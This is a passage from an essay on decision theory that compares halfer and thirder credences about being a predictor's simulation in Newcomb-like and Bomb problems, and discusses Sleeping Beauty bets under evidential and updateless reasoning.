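How you assign these credences matters. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, then simulates you on tails and fills the box at random on heads, which makes her 75% accurate. There are two common ways to work out how likely you are to be the simulation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the simulation and the original, so their credence that they are the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count one choice on heads and two on tails, and treat all three as equally likely to be the present one, so their credence is 1/3.

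A halfer and a thirder both one-box when the other box holds $1,000. If it holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is still the better policy, with an average payoff of $750,000 compared with $650,000 for two-boxing. But the halfer now takes both boxes, because her expected gain from one-boxing is 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 and her expected loss is 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000. The thirder still takes one box, because her expected gain is about $333,000 and her expected loss is about $267,000.

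Cooper and colleagues extend the thirders' method to cases without literal simulations. In one of their examples, a woman can treat her twin as if, for each choice, the twin ran three simulations of her and, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did. The twin chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one original, and the woman's credence that she is the original is only 1/7. Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs about one's location make the best advance policy acceptable under CDT if other agents' behaviour depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy. If their behaviour can jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work. Behaviour jumps in this way for the predictor in the previous section who fills the box only if she is at least 95% confident of one-boxing.

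Their result also doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the best policy, because other policies may be acceptable too. With the $10 and $100 boxes, someone who is 95% sure that she takes A will find A better whether she is the original or the simulation. Bomb has the same problem if the simulation sees a bomb:

- If you are confident that you take Right, the original almost always sees a bomb, so you are about equally likely to be the original or the simulation. Taking Left saves the original $100 if you are the simulation and kills you if you aren't. You therefore take Right.
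- If you are confident that you take Left, the original almost never sees a bomb, so you are almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would cause the predictor to plant a bomb for someone who is going to take Left. You therefore take Left.

Your forecast of your own choice thus determines which policy you follow. This reasoning also assumes that the simulated you cares what happens to the original. If you care only about yourself, you gain nothing by protecting an original who is somebody else, so you take Right.

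### Updating and accepting the loss

A follower of EDT can also reject the demand to be consistent with an earlier standpoint. *Sleeping Beauty* is the usual name for a puzzle in which experimenters toss a fair coin and put a woman, Beauty, to sleep. They wake her once on heads and twice on tails, and she can't tell which awakening it is. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses a set of bets that seems to show that a thirder shouldn't follow EDT. With convenient numbers, they are:

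| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet offered before the experiment | 17 | −14 |
| Bet offered at each awakening | −19 | 6 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −2 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment is worth $1.50 on average, so Beauty takes it. When she wakes up, she thinks tails has probability 2/3, and under EDT her choice is evidence that she chooses the same way at the other awakening. Betting now is therefore worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67. She takes that bet too, and loses $2 in total however the coin landed. An updateless agent refuses the bets at the awakenings because, with the prior probability of 1/2 for tails, they are worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 19 = −$3.50.

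The post replies that the rational choice depends on which options Beauty has. If she can commit before the experiment, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she never gets to choose or reject as a whole the combination of bets that guarantees a loss. When she wakes up, she has one bet to consider, and she should use what she now believes. The post applies the same rule to counterfactual mugging. You should commit to paying if you can do so beforehand, but if you first hear of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, you should keep your $100, because the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist.

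This position is consistent and treats a forecast like any other information. If you can commit before you hear the forecast, you should consider how your response will affect it. If you have already heard it and are still free to choose, you should believe it as far as the evidence supports it and do what now looks best, which in Bomb means paying the $100.

The drawback is that the right act can depend on whether someone happened to offer you a way to bind yourself, even if you would have accepted at once. The post acknowledges that some people take it as a basic principle that their choices should be best by the prior, and it doesn't claim to show that they are wrong. An offer of commitment makes no difference to these people because they already act as though they had accepted it, so they would take Left even on finding the bomb.
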